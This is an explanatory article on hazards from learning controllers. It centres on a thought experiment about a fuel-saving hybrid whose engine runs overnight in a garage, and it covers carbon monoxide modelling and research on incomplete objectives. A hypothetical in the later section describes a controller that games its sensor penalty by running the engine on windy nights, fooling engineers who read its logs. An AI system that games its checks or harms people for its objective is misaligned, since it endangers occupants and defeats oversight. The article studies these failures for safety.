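# Unforeseen Hazards from Controllers That Learn

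## The hybrid car in the garage and the terms needed to discuss it

A controller is a system that reads sensors and sets actuators, such as an engine, fan or boiler, to reach a goal. A thermostat is a simple controller, and the software that switches a hybrid car between its petrol engine and electric motor is a more elaborate one. Engineers have usually written a controller's rules themselves, but they can also give it a goal, a measure of progress and some freedom to try things, and let it find the rules. Such a controller may reach its goal in a way that nobody on the design team considered, and some of those ways hurt people. An unforeseen hazard is one that the designers did not predict, whether or not they could have. The subject belongs to machine learning, safety engineering and law. Its standard example is a thought experiment by Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington.

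### The thought experiment

In *Is the law ready for driverless cars?*, a short essay in *Communications of the ACM*, Calo (2018) imagines a future in which driverless cars are common and safer than human drivers. One manufacturer sells a hybrid that also reduces its own environmental impact over time. Its designers have given it the objective of greater fuel efficiency and let it experiment with how its systems run, as long as it follows the rules of the road and meets passengers' expectations. About a month after the cars go on sale, the software in one of them finds that the car is more efficient overall if it starts the day with a full battery, so it runs the petrol engine overnight in the garage. Carbon monoxide from the exhaust kills everyone in the household.

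Calo invented this scenario to pose a problem for courts, which ordinarily hold a company liable only for kinds of harm it could foresee. In the scenario, the designers knew that their car might crash, or run out of fuel and strand somebody, but they had never considered that it might poison anyone.

A variant appears in Stanford CIS's *Self-Driving Cars, Thinking Machines Will Test Limits Of Tort Law*, an undated press piece that quotes him. There the car has already taught itself always to start the day with a full battery, and one evening the owners forget to plug it in. The engine is then the only source of charge, so it runs. The habit in the essay is dangerous as soon as the software makes its discovery, but in the variant it is harmless as long as someone plugs the car in, so a tester who always did that would see nothing odd.

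In the essay, the car "decides" to run the engine. That wording is natural in a story but unhelpful in analysis, and Calo (2015) had himself warned against it in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*. He preferred "emergence" to "autonomy" because autonomy suggests that a robot makes a choice, and he saw little to gain from pretending that the robots of the day had "anything like intent". The events in the garage can be described in plainer terms.

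### Policy, objective and learning

The car's controller observes things like the battery's charge, the time of day and whether a charging cable is live. It controls the engine, the motor and the charger. Its policy is the rule, programmed or learned, that maps what it observes to what it does. "If the battery's charge falls below a fifth of its capacity, start the engine" could be one line of a programmed policy. The controller's objective is the quantity that its builders want it to maximise or minimise.

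The essay names no learning method, but an objective plus leeway to experiment comes close to the definition of reinforcement learning: learning a policy by trying actions and favouring those that earn more reward. The objective is then the total reward. If the car burns *f* litres of fuel in an hour, the designers might set the reward for that hour at minus *f*, so that over *T* hours of a fixed routine the total is

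R = −(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_T)

and the best policy is the one that brings R closest to zero.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a day's driving takes 5 litres when the battery starts low and 3.5 litres when it starts full, and that the engine can fill the battery overnight for 1 litre. A day without the overnight run scores −5. A day with it scores −4.5. The controller needs no theory of batteries to find this out. It needs only to have tried both kinds of night often enough for the difference to show, after which the higher score pulls the policy towards running the engine. R stays exactly the same if the garage fills with gas, since R counts litres and nothing else. (Calo gives no figures, and in a real hybrid the saving might not exist.)

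Engineers build machines this way partly to save labour. As Calo explains, they can set goals and train a system to meet them instead of writing separate code for every behaviour. The results can also be good in ways nobody expected. Calo mentions that Gillette reportedly fed parameters into a program of this sort and got a patentable toothbrush design. But a search with enough freedom to find the toothbrush can also find the overnight engine run, and engineers can't distinguish the two by score alone.

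It also matters when a controller learns. An adaptive controller keeps changing its policy or parameters in use. The imagined car has an adaptive controller. It makes its discovery a month after the sale, and another car of the same model, with a different driveway and commute, might never make it. A frozen controller learned in development and no longer changes in use. In a frozen version of the story, the maker trains the policy in a simulator that models fuel, batteries and roads but not garages, and every car leaves the factory ready to run its engine at night. This behaviour should be easier to catch, because it exists before anyone buys the car and every copy shares it.

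Official definitions of AI include both kinds. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that keeps a public database of AI harms, notes in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* that AI systems vary in their "adaptiveness after deployment".

### Hazard, harm and incident

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. In the garage example, the hazard is carbon monoxide building up where people sleep, and the harm is the poisoning. If the family had spent that night elsewhere, the hazard would still have existed, but it would not have harmed them.

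The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), the British regulator for consumer goods, commissioned a study of AI in consumer products from the Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services. The study, OPSS (2024), defines harm broadly as an adverse impact on individuals, the environment, property, animals or businesses, including mental and economic damage as well as injury. It defines risk as the combination of the level of a hazard and the likelihood that it will cause harm.

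The OECD defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which "the development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. It defines an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to such an incident. Engineers use "hazard" slightly differently. An engineer would call the gas in the garage the hazard, while the OECD would use the term for the whole episode of an engine running at night and an alarm going off in time. A total of "incidents and hazards" therefore includes both events that caused harm and events that could have.

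The garage case fits the OECD's definition only because the definition includes the word "use", since nothing in the garage malfunctions. The engine starts on command, the charger fills the battery, the sensors report the charge correctly, and the learning software does what its programmers wrote it to do, which is to find ways of burning less fuel. An inspector would find no departure from specification in this car, as one could with a broken part or a coding error. If a relay stuck and held the engine on all night, the family would be in the same danger, but a mechanic could find the relay and show that it departs from its specification. If a programmer typed the wrong sign and the engine started when the battery was full, a reviewer could check the code against the specification and find the mismatch.

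An engineer might answer that the specification was wrong, and that a fuel objective that doesn't mention exhaust in enclosed spaces is a design error like any other. That seems fair, but nobody has reason to doubt the specification until the omission matters, and checking each component against it will never reveal what it omits.

In the British study, OPSS describes a similar failure in a household cleaning robot. Its makers train and optimise it in a room without open stairs, and it may then behave unsafely in a house that has them. Again, no part needs to be faulty. OPSS lists the example under "robustness and predictability", and considers problems in that category the main way AI could turn a consumer product into a physical hazard.

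### Three meanings of "unforeseen"

People use "unforeseen" for at least three different situations, and arguments about blame and prevention go wrong when they slide from one to another.

An *unpredicted route* is a way of pursuing the objective that the controller's designers did not think of, although they may have considered the harm that results. If a car learned to save fuel by coasting through junctions and then hit a cyclist, the coasting would surprise its designers, but they would already have considered collisions.

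An *unpredicted kind of harm* is a type of injury the designers did not think of, even if they knew about the behaviour that causes it. A maker might know that its hybrid starts the engine to recharge the battery and still never think of the danger in a closed garage.

*An unpredictable hazard.* The designers could not have predicted the route or the kind of harm, whatever reasonable effort they made.

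As Calo tells it, both the route to harm and the kind of harm in the garage case were unpredicted. It is much less clear that the harm was unpredictable, because ordinary hybrids that don't learn already do something similar. The *Car Talk* column in Arkansas Online explains that a Toyota hybrid left switched on may start its petrol engine from time to time to charge the battery. It adds that the car turns itself off after about an hour in park, so Toyota evidently considered that people might forget to switch it off.

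Near misses have also been reported, though the evidence is thin. In *Carbon monoxide alert*, an unverified post on an electric-car forum, the owner of a plug-in hybrid says a young driver left the car in accessory mode overnight in an attached garage, without connecting the charger. As best the owner could tell, the heater and accessories drained the battery, and the engine started in order to recharge it. In the morning, detectors in the house, twenty feet away, read more than 800 parts per million. This is very nearly the forgotten-cable variant, but conventional programming produced it. The Drive's *Porsche Owner's Family Nearly Suffocates From Keyless Ignition, Auto Start-Stop Glitch* describes a garage that filled with gas before an alarm went off, through a combination of keyless ignition, a fuel-saving system that stops and restarts the engine, and a distracted owner. An engineering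 paper, *Automotive Carbon Monoxide Emissions in a Closed Garage*, found that even a car with a catalytic converter could eventually produce lethal levels.

A designer who knew of such cases could have asked what a fuel-saving controller might do in a garage at night. So the thought experiment is better evidence that designers would miss such a hazard than that they could not have found it. Learning increases the number of ways such a hazard can arise. The engineer who wrote the Toyota's recharging rule could ask where it might be dangerous, but an engineer working on the imagined car would first have to guess that the controller will learn such a rule.

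Interactions between several systems provide better examples of unpredictable behavior. Calo cites the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010 and a book that was listed for millions of dollars. In both cases, programs responded to one another in ways that nobody had expected, and no single designer was considering the whole system.

### How much harm is on record

The most direct attempt to answer this for household products comes from Britain's OPSS. It updated a 2021 study with desk research between May and September 2024, and again found that evidence of actual harm from AI in consumer products was limited, that many of the risks were theoretical, and that the potential harms were greater than the actual ones.

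Its numbers come from the OECD's monitor, which collects incidents and hazards from news reports.

| What the monitor held when the UK study consulted it | Entries |
|---|---|
| All countries and industries | 11,536 |
| Consumer products, all countries | 167 |
| Consumer products, UK, December 2017 to June 2024 | 4 |

Consumer products thus made up about 1.4 per cent of the entries, and even that figure is too high. The British examples included an AI-generated picture of the most beautiful man and woman in the country, facial recognition in shops, and bots that bought up toys for resale. OPSS found nothing about household items among the entries it reviewed. The study did not cover vehicles, so it would not have counted a real death like the one in the thought experiment.

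The study and its 2021 predecessor give several reasons for the shortage of evidence, and only some are reassuring. Those suggest that there was little harm. The products were immature and few people owned them. In 2023 only 8 per cent of consumers reported owning a smart washing machine, and 4 per cent a smart oven or hob. Manufacturers may have taken care over safety, and AI may even have prevented some accidents. The other reasons suggest that some harm went unrecorded. The monitor relied on reputable news outlets and took no open submissions, court judgments or regulators' decisions. When something goes wrong, investigators find it hard to establish what part the AI played, and manufacturers publish little about how they assess these risks. The OECD's *AI Incidents* acknowledges that it starts from the media because many other incidents never become public.

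The argument from low ownership is also becoming outdated. Less than a year after the study, *AI's Evolving Role in Product Safety* (OPSS, 2025) said that market demand for AI-driven consumer products had "rapidly accelerated".

Three later records in the OECD's monitor describe other hazards, but none describes a controller that learned a dangerous way of meeting its objective. *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025), logged in November 2025, describes a chatbot toy that told children how to light matches, among other things. *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026), from February 2026, describes a flaw that could have let strangers take control of about 7,000 vacuum cleaners and watch through their cameras. *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026), from the same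 month, reports a physical injury after a robot collided with an elderly person. The monitor attributes that incident to a malfunction or a failure to operate safely.

A newer total also cannot be compared directly with the 167, because the OECD changed its method in November 2024. Language models now sort the news into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, and the OECD is relabelling the older entries to match. It does not independently verify the news reports.

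The AI Incident Database, a separate public catalogue, has also grown. Atherton (2026) reports 148 new entries between May and July 2026, some of them about autonomous vehicles, but cautions that entries can trail the events by very different lengths of time, so the figure does not measure how much went wrong that summer. *Most AI harm comes from software, not robots, 1,400 incidents show* (2026), on the trade site PPC Land, covers an analysis of the catalogue by Paligo, a documentation company. Of 1,406 incidents up to March 2026, 49 per cent involved software alone, nearly twice the share of all physical systems together, which would put physical systems at roughly a quarter. Their true share may differ greatly, because the catalogue includes only incidents that reporters noticed and editors entered.

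The gap could be especially wide for learned strategies. The OECD's monitor includes only news events tagged with an AI-related concept. If the family in the garage had been real, the first reports would probably have described a car left running overnight. The deaths would have been recorded as an ordinary carbon monoxide accident unless someone later checked the controller's logs and a newspaper published what they found.

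## How saving energy can produce carbon monoxide

Carbon monoxide forms when a fuel containing carbon, such as petrol or gas, burns with too little oxygen to turn all its carbon into carbon dioxide. It has no colour or smell, and its early symptoms resemble flu without the fever, according to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). A controller that saves energy could expose people to it by running an engine in an enclosed space, as in Calo's garage. It could also reduce the air supply to a boiler's burner, so that less heat escapes up the flue. Or it could slow down a ventilation fan, which saves electricity and keeps warm air indoors.

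The same equation describes all of these cases. Engines and air-starved burners increase how fast carbon monoxide enters a room, and a slower fan reduces how fast air carries it out.

### The garage, with numbers

Suppose a garage has a volume of V cubic metres, an engine in it emits G grams of carbon monoxide an hour, and Q cubic metres of air pass through each hour. If the gas mixes evenly and the incoming air is clean, the concentration C, in grams per cubic metre, follows

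V dC/dt = G − QC

The engine adds G grams an hour and the outgoing air removes QC grams. The concentration stops rising when these are equal, at C = G/Q. Until then, the gap between C and its final value shrinks at a rate of Q/V, so in a garage that starts with clean air

C(t) = (G/Q)(1 − e^(−Qt/V))

Halving the airflow Q doubles the final carbon monoxide concentration from G/Q to 2G/Q, where G is the rate at which the gas is emitted. The garage also takes twice as long to approach that level. In the first few minutes, the concentration rises at about G/V, where V is the garage's volume, almost regardless of the airflow.

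For G, EPA's *Idling Vehicle Emissions for Passenger Cars, Light-Duty Trucks, and Heavy-Duty Trucks* (2008) gives 71.2 grams an hour for an average petrol car. This is a modelled average for the American fleet of July 2008 on a warm day, including some very old cars. For V, *Reducing the risk of accidental death due to vehicle-related carbon monoxide poisoning* (1998) uses 90 cubic metres, the size of a two-car garage. *Air and Pollutant Transport from Attached Garages to Residential Living Spaces* (Emmerich, Gorfain and colleagues, 2003) reviews tests that found between 0.3 and 1.5 air changes an hour with the garage door closed and between 17 and 103 with it open. At one air change an hour, Q is 90 cubic metres an hour, and the final concentration is 71.2/90, or 0.79 grams per cubic metre, which is about 680 parts per million (ppm).

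| Air changes per hour | Q (m³ per hour) | After 1 hour (ppm) | After 8 hours (ppm) | Final level (ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (lowest, door closed) | 27 | 590 | 2,060 | 2,270 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 540 | 1,340 | 1,360 |
| 1 | 90 | 430 | 680 | 680 |
| 1.5 (highest, door closed) | 135 | 350 | 450 | 450 |
| 17 (lowest, door open) | 1,530 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

These levels can kill someone in the garage. The 1998 study simulated many combinations of emission and ventilation rates and put the risk of death from three hours in the garage at 16 to 21 per cent. Emmerich and colleagues add that this research found an approximate threshold for accidental deaths at an emission rate of 1 gram a minute. EPA's average car exceeds that threshold, emitting 1.19 grams a minute.

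But Calo's household is asleep in the house, so a second equation has to follow the gas through the wall:

W dH/dt = qC − PH

Here H is the concentration in the house, W is the volume of the house, q is the airflow from the garage into the house, and P is the total airflow through the house. If the garage stays at C for long enough, H settles at (q/P)C. For example, if a tenth of the house's incoming air comes from the garage, the house ends up with a tenth of the garage's concentration.

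A tenth is a reasonable figure for winter. One team in the review measured 8 to 9 per cent in cool weather and about 1 per cent in warm weather. For its winter model, it assumed 10 per cent and half an air change an hour in the house. In a separate test in Alaska, carbon monoxide in the house peaked about five hours after it peaked in the garage, at about a tenth of the garage's peak level.

With those winter values and one air change an hour in the garage, carbon monoxide in the house reaches 27 ppm after two hours, 51 after four and 66 after eight, and eventually levels off at 68. Greiner and Schwab's *Carbon Monoxide Exposure from a Vehicle in a Garage* gives the American limits for outdoor air as 9 ppm averaged over eight hours and 35 ppm over one hour. The house averages 43 ppm over the eight hours, nearly five times the eight-hour limit, and passes 35 ppm about two and a half hours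 after the engine starts.

An alarm might still not sound. UL 2034, the American standard for household alarms, requires one to sound within four hours at 70 ppm, within 50 minutes at 150 ppm and within 15 minutes at 400 ppm. Carbon monoxide that levels off at 68 ppm stays just below the lowest of these thresholds.

So with mid-range figures the household would probably wake up ill. Killing them would take a leakier wall, a tighter garage or a dirtier engine, and all of these exist. Greiner and Schwab investigated an Iowa house where 41 per cent of the leakage came through the garage. The house had only 0.17 air changes an hour, and the garage 0.88. With those values, the same engine and a 90-cubic-metre garage, the two equations give roughly 215 ppm in the house after eight hours, still climbing towards 320. An alarm meeting the standard should sound well before then, but a family without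 one would have no warning.

How long the engine runs matters as much as the building does. Calo's engine runs overnight. If the battery instead filled in one hour and the engine then stopped, carbon monoxide in the house from the first example would peak at about 17 ppm an hour or so later.

### Where the model is weakest

Assuming that G is constant is the least realistic part of this. Greiner and Schwab started the Iowa family's cold 1991 Ford in its garage, left it running for two minutes with the door open, backed it out and closed the door. The garage reached 500 ppm. With EPA's average, the equation gives about 23 ppm after two minutes, even with the door closed. A cold engine runs on a rich mixture and its catalytic converter doesn't yet work, so it emits most of its carbon monoxide at the start. The Ford's tailpipe gas contained 87,200 ppm a minute after starting but only 300 ppm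 after 15 minutes of driving.

A warm modern engine might therefore emit far less than the average used here, at least for a while. *Automotive Carbon Monoxide Emissions in a Closed Garage*, the engineering paper mentioned earlier, explains why that doesn't last, even in a car with a catalytic converter and an oxygen sensor. As the engine uses up the oxygen in the garage, its mixture becomes richer, so G rises as the night goes on. Predicting how long carbon monoxide would take to reach a lethal level therefore required a computer model that tracked oxygen as well.

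EPA's figure also covers short periods of idling, in traffic or at a drive-through, and the agency warns that very cold weather increases emissions. An engine charging a battery works harder than an idling one. If the controller starts and stops the engine several times on a cold night, each start may bring another surge in emissions.

The last row of the table is less reassuring than it looks. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), most of the deaths from vehicle exhaust in garages happened with doors or windows open. An opening does not ensure that the gas mixes evenly or leaves quickly. When Greiner and Schwab filled the Iowa garage with theatrical smoke and opened the main door, the smoke stayed until they opened a second door in the opposite wall.

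Their case also shows how easily people miss this source. Over several weeks, heating technicians and the local utility looked for the gas in the house and repeatedly suspected the furnace, but none of them considered the car. One of them measured 25 ppm throughout the house, where the family had headaches and their toddler was lethargic.

### Deaths from engines left running

Engines have killed people in their homes this way without any learning software. The 1998 study put accidental deaths from vehicle exhaust in the United States at several hundred a year. A more recent case report, *There's No Place Like Home… for Carbon Monoxide Poisoning*, gives about 430 deaths a year from all unintentional carbon monoxide poisoning, excluding fires.

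These totals cover much more than poisonings in attached garages. To isolate those cases, Hampson (2011), in *Residential carbon monoxide poisoning from motor vehicles*, collected American news reports daily from March 2007 to September 2009. According to the case report, which apparently cites this work, 8 per cent of the poisonings came from a vehicle left running in a garage, and the death rate in these cases seemed to be significantly higher than for other sources. Neither the official totals nor the 8 per cent figure separates cars with keyless ignition from other cars.

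Keyless ignition removed a protection that drivers had probably never thought about. Under an existing federal rule, as the law firm Kreindler's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* explains, a car must not be able to run after the driver takes the key out. With a metal key, anyone who walked into the house with the key had necessarily stopped the engine. An electronic fob can leave the car while the engine keeps going, and a quiet engine gives little sign of it. Kreindler describes a university professor who did this in 2009. Exhaust filled her home as she slept, leaving her with brain damage and killing her partner. (The firm litigates such cases, so it has an interest in them, but the mechanism is not in dispute.)

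The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates American vehicles, recognised the danger in 2011. Its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Theft Protection and Rollaway Prevention* mentions drivers who leave the engine running and the risk of carbon monoxide poisoning in an enclosed area. NHTSA proposed a modest remedy, which Safety+Health's *NHTSA addresses keyless ignition systems* describes as an audible warning when someone tries to leave a keyless car without switching it off.

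Congress later passed the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, which requires NHTSA to write a rule under which keyless cars shut their engines down automatically, according to The Safety Record's *Congress Forces NHTSA to Address Keyless Safety Hazards*. Some manufacturers had already fitted such a feature. The deadline for the rule was November 2023, according to Repairer Driven News' *Keyless ignition automatic engine shutoff to be required by Nov. 2023* (2022). *Automatic Shut-Off*, an undated page from a campaign group, describes the standard as pending. It is unclear whether NHTSA has since finished it.

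Even a finished rule might not cover Calo's car. Congress had in mind engines that people leave on by mistake. A timer that starts when the driver walks away from a running engine would not necessarily stop an engine that the car later starts by itself.

The closest match to the thought experiment is a hybrid whose engine restarts to recharge the battery, but the evidence for this case is much weaker. The owner's forum account of detectors reading over 800 ppm is unverified, though at least physically plausible, and nobody died. According to the equations, carbon monoxide would reach 800 ppm in the house only with a tight garage and a large leak, but it would easily reach that level in the garage itself.

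### A burner given less air

A boiler or furnace controller faces a subtler version of the problem, because here less air really does mean less waste, up to a point. Natural gas is mostly methane, which burns completely as

CH₄ + 2O₂ → CO₂ + 2H₂O

One volume of methane needs about nine and a half volumes of air. Engineers supply more because gas and air never mix perfectly, and without some excess air, parts of the flame would run short of oxygen. But the flame also heats the excess air, which carries that heat out through the flue. If the flue gas is 150°C hotter than the incoming air, every additional 10 per cent of air carries away roughly half a per cent of the fuel's heat. A controller that trims the air reliably saves a little fuel with each cut, until the flame starts to run short of oxygen and carbon monoxide rises steeply.

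Rewarding a controller for efficiency discourages carbon monoxide, because the gas is partly burnt fuel and emitting it wastes energy, but the effect is far too small. Burning a mole of carbon monoxide releases 283 kilojoules, and burning a mole of methane releases 802. If one carbon atom in a hundred leaves as carbon monoxide, the boiler loses about 0.35 per cent of its heat, and the flue gas contains about 1,000 ppm of carbon monoxide. Cutting the excess air by ten percentage points would save more heat than that. A controller that optimises only efficiency could therefore let carbon monoxide reach 1,000 ppm in the flue and still save energy overall.

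Carbon monoxide from an appliance puts people at risk when a vent is blocked, cracked or missing. The furnace in the Iowa house produced 163 ppm in its flue gas, but Greiner and Schwab detected none indoors. In the mid-2000s CPSC attributed about 80 American deaths a year to heating systems, water heaters, ranges and ovens. It advised owners never to block ventilation openings, because complete combustion needs fresh air.

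The design of some appliances can starve their flames of air. Gas Networks Ireland's *Appliance safety* warns that the grills on certain cookers can quickly produce fatal amounts of carbon monoxide if used with the grill door closed. It recommends room-sealed boilers, which draw their air from outdoors and vent their exhaust there. If a controller cut the air to one of these boilers too far, it would mostly waste fuel and pollute the air outside.

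Learned control of combustion already exists at a much larger scale. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a reinforcement learning system for adjusting coal-fired boilers that was deployed in four Chinese power stations. The developers trained its policy on one to two years of operating records and on a simulator learned from those records, so training required no experiments on a live boiler. Human operators carried out the system's recommendations, and the developers planned to retrain it every few months.

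Its reward at each step was

r = 0.8 × (combustion efficiency) + 0.2 × (reduction in nitrogen oxides)

Cutting excess air usually lowers nitrogen oxides too, so both parts of this reward favour less air. The reward does not include carbon monoxide. Zhan and colleagues name load, internal pressure and temperature as safety constraints. They weight violations by expert opinion and keep the expected total below a threshold. They introduce the list with "such as", and mention elsewhere that a plant must keep its pollutants below a certain level, so the power stations may well have had a separate carbon monoxide limit.

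In tests at one station, each lasting 60 to 90 minutes, efficiency rose by up to 0.52 per cent. Oxygen in the flue gas fell, as expected from a policy that had learned to use less air. Unburnt carbon in the ash also fell, which is good evidence that the flame had enough oxygen, but this is only indirect evidence about carbon monoxide, and only for those tests. The same reward would be much more worrying in a domestic boiler with a damaged flue, because a power station sends its exhaust up a tall chimney and has operators watching hundreds of sensors.

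### Ventilation cut to save power

Fans offer a bigger saving than burners. A standard engineering rule is that the power an ideal fan needs is proportional to the cube of the airflow. Halving the airflow cuts the power to an eighth but doubles the final concentration of whatever the fan was removing. A controller penalized for electricity use but not for pollution would slow the fan to the lowest speed its builders allow.

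Researchers who work on road tunnels have understood from the beginning that saving fan energy can let carbon monoxide build up, because tunnel fans are there to remove exhaust. *Tunnel ventilation control via an actor-critic algorithm employing nonparametric policy gradients*, by Chu, Hong and Park, describes the task as keeping carbon monoxide and visibility at adequate levels while running jet fans that use a lot of energy. *Tunnel ventilation controller design using an RLS-based natural actor-critic algorithm*, by Chu, Park and Hong, presents a companion design that also aims to keep contaminants below an acceptable level. In this line of work, the reward combines the pollutant level with power consumption. The controller is therefore penalized for measured carbon monoxide, and how well the penalty protects drivers depends on its size relative to the reward for saving electricity.

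Programmed controllers already reduce ventilation to save energy in enclosed car parks. Designers size the exhaust fans for the busiest moments, so running them at full speed all day wastes power. Energy Code Ace's *Enclosed Parking Garages* explains that carbon monoxide in a typical car park is a concern mainly in the morning, at lunchtime and at the end of the day. The California Energy Commission (2023) therefore requires large car parks to detect contaminants and be able to reduce the airflow to half the design capacity or less.

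The Californian rules set requirements for the quality and placement of carbon monoxide sensors. They also require ventilation of at least 0.15 cubic feet a minute for each square foot while the car park is scheduled to be occupied, which is about one air change an hour under a three-metre ceiling. This minimum applies even if a sensor wrongly reads zero. A learned controller could work within the same two requirements, and it could then experiment only with the airflow above the minimum.

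Controllers for ordinary buildings tend to measure carbon dioxide rather than carbon monoxide. *A Unified Python Framework for Direct PPO-based Control of AHUs* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for air-handling units, the machines that heat, cool and circulate the air in large buildings. An early version of the controller always took in 50 per cent outside air, even when the building was empty, which wasted energy. The newer version brings in plenty of outside air only when that air is cooler or drier than the air indoors. Otherwise it admits just what the occupants need, "essentially sealing the structure's thermal envelope". It works out that need from carbon dioxide, which people breathe out, and does not take carbon monoxide into account.

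*Advanced Optimal Control of Indoor Environmental Devices for Indoor Air Quality* applies reinforcement learning to a home with a ventilation system, an air purifier and a kitchen hood. The pollutants it gives as examples are particles and carbon dioxide. These may be adequate for a home with no garage or burner. In other homes, extractor fans can do harm that neither measurement is designed to detect, because they lower the indoor pressure and can draw air down a flue.

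This happened in the Iowa house when Greiner and Schwab ran the kitchen hood, two bathroom fans and the clothes dryer together, with the doors and vents set for the worst case. The flow in the water heater's vent reversed, then returned to normal within a minute after the burner lit. They later solved the family's original problem with a fan that drew 131 litres of air a second out of the garage, so that air flowed from the house to the garage instead of the other way. That fan also reversed the flow in the water heater's vent when the burner was off, so they added an opening for fresh air and a powered vent with a safety shut-off.

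The garage fan runs continuously, so a controller that minimised electricity use would treat its power use as waste. Halving the fan's speed would save most of that power but might let garage air back into the house. A carbon dioxide sensor would give some accidental protection, since exhaust also contains carbon dioxide and the controller would respond with more ventilation. But the sensor can't measure the proportion of carbon emitted as monoxide, which rises when an engine or a burner runs short of air.

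## Objectives that leave something out

When its battery is low at night, Calo's car can either do nothing, run the engine, or message its owner to ask for the charging cable. The table below scores these actions using the same invented figures as before: 5 litres for a day's driving on a low battery, 3.5 on a full one, and 1 to fully charge the battery overnight. In this example, the owner responds to one message in five.

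| Overnight action | Petrol burned by the next evening | Score | Carbon monoxide in the house (not in the objective) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 litres | −5 | None |
| Run the engine | 4.5 litres | −4.5 | 66 ppm after eight hours with mid-range airflow, about 215 ppm in a leaky house |
| Ask the owner | 4.7 litres on average | −4.7 | None |

Running the engine scores highest, though narrowly, and would still do so if the last column showed 6,600 ppm. Asking scores −5 + 1.5*p*, where *p* is the probability that the owner responds, so the fuel objective would favour this safe action over running the engine (−4.5) if *p* exceeded a third.

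Suppose the makers notice the gas and fit a carbon monoxide sensor beside the garage's main door. They subtract 2 from the score for any night when the sensor reads more than 35 ppm. On a still night, the exhaust spreads through the garage and reaches the sensor, so running the engine scores −6.5. When the wind blows against the main door, fresh air leaks in around the sensor and pushes the exhaust through the far wall into the house. The sensor may then stay below 35 ppm, in which case running the engine scores −4.5 again.

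If the controller receives a weather forecast and keeps experimenting, it could learn to run the engine only on windy nights, when the largest share of the exhaust goes into the house. The sensor's readings would still fall, so an engineer checking the logs would probably conclude that the penalty had worked.

With the fuel-only objective, the gas is a *side effect*, a change in the world that the objective does not measure. The windy-night policy is *reward hacking*, because it scores well on the measured objective but does badly at what the designers wanted. The terms overlap, since the fuel-only car also scores well while doing something its designers would hate. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a catalogue of unintended strategies, sorts such cases by whether the reward is flawed or the learning environment has bugs and gaps, and notes that this boundary is also fuzzy. The labels are useful mainly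 because they suggest different repairs. Engineers can often deal with a side effect by measuring it, but adding a sensor may not stop reward hacking, because a policy that has learned to avoid one sensor may learn to avoid another.

Even with a well-placed sensor, a penalty can fail if it has the wrong shape. If letting the gas reach a level *x* saves fuel worth *ax*, and the designers penalise it by *kx*², the total, *ax* − *kx*², is highest at *x* = *a*/2*k*, which is above zero however large they make *k*. A penalty of *kx* would make zero the best level whenever *k* is greater than *a*. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, proves a result of this kind for a simulated humanoid robot. The reward for standing still was nearly flat around zero speed, and the robot still received 85 per cent of it at 0.2 metres a second, so it crept forward whenever it was told to stand. Adding a penalty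 proportional to speed reduced the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres a second.

### How much harm an omission can do

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses the general case mathematically. In its model, people value L features of the world and always prefer more of each. Because of a shared limit, beyond some point a robot can raise one feature only by lowering another. The robot's objective includes only some of the features, and each feature has a minimum value.

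Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimising settles on a final state, every feature missing from the objective is at its lowest possible value in that state. Otherwise, the robot could lower a missing feature a little, use the freed capacity to raise a feature in the objective, and increase its score, so it would not have settled yet.

That might be tolerable, if the floors are tolerable. The second theorem says when it is not. Name any level of overall welfare, however low. Complete optimisation of any incomplete objective will take the world below it, under two conditions:

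- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than the named level. This tends to hold when each further unit of a good thing is worth less and less compared with what it uses up.
- At least one missing feature has a low enough floor.

In the garage, the features are saved petrol and clean air. The petrol satisfies the first condition, because a car that burns 5 litres a day can't save more than 5, and no family would trade its life for that saving. Whether the second condition holds depends on the building. Under an open carport, the engine can hardly affect the air in the bedrooms, so the fuel objective does little damage. With an attached garage, the engine may make the air lethal.

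The theorem assumes that the robot optimises without limit and can make any trade-off that physics allows. Real controllers have a few actuators and stop far short of the optimum, and the theorem doesn't establish how soon the damage begins. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example suggests it may begin late. In their model of a content recommender, designers care about four features but reward only two. Overall welfare first rises, then levels off and falls, whichever two the designers choose. A designer who checked during the rise would take it as evidence that the objective was sound.

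They also show that a person can keep the robot useful by regularly revising its objective. This works if the objective always names the features that matter most at the time, the robot gives something up only to gain something else, and the world changes slowly compared with the revisions. The garage example doesn't meet the last condition, because a house can fill with gas in one night and a carmaker might review its fleet once a month. Their other remedy, holding the missing features constant, resembles the penalties for side effects that some researchers build into objectives.

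Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether improving the score could ever make the true outcome worse. Write J₁(π) for the total reward of a policy π under the measured objective, and J₂(π) for its total under the true one. The pair of rewards is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′, among those available, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

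One such pair is enough, and the garage supplies it: take π as doing nothing and π′ as running the engine.

An omission doesn't always make a reward hackable. In one of their examples, a robot cleans some or all of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. If the owner rewards only the attic and bedroom, no choice of rooms can score higher than another but be worth less. If the owner rewards only the attic, cleaning it alone scores 1 and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2. Roughly, designers can leave things out as long as the omissions together never outweigh anything they include. Leaving out clean air breaks this rule when the reward counts half a litre of petrol, because clean air matters far more.

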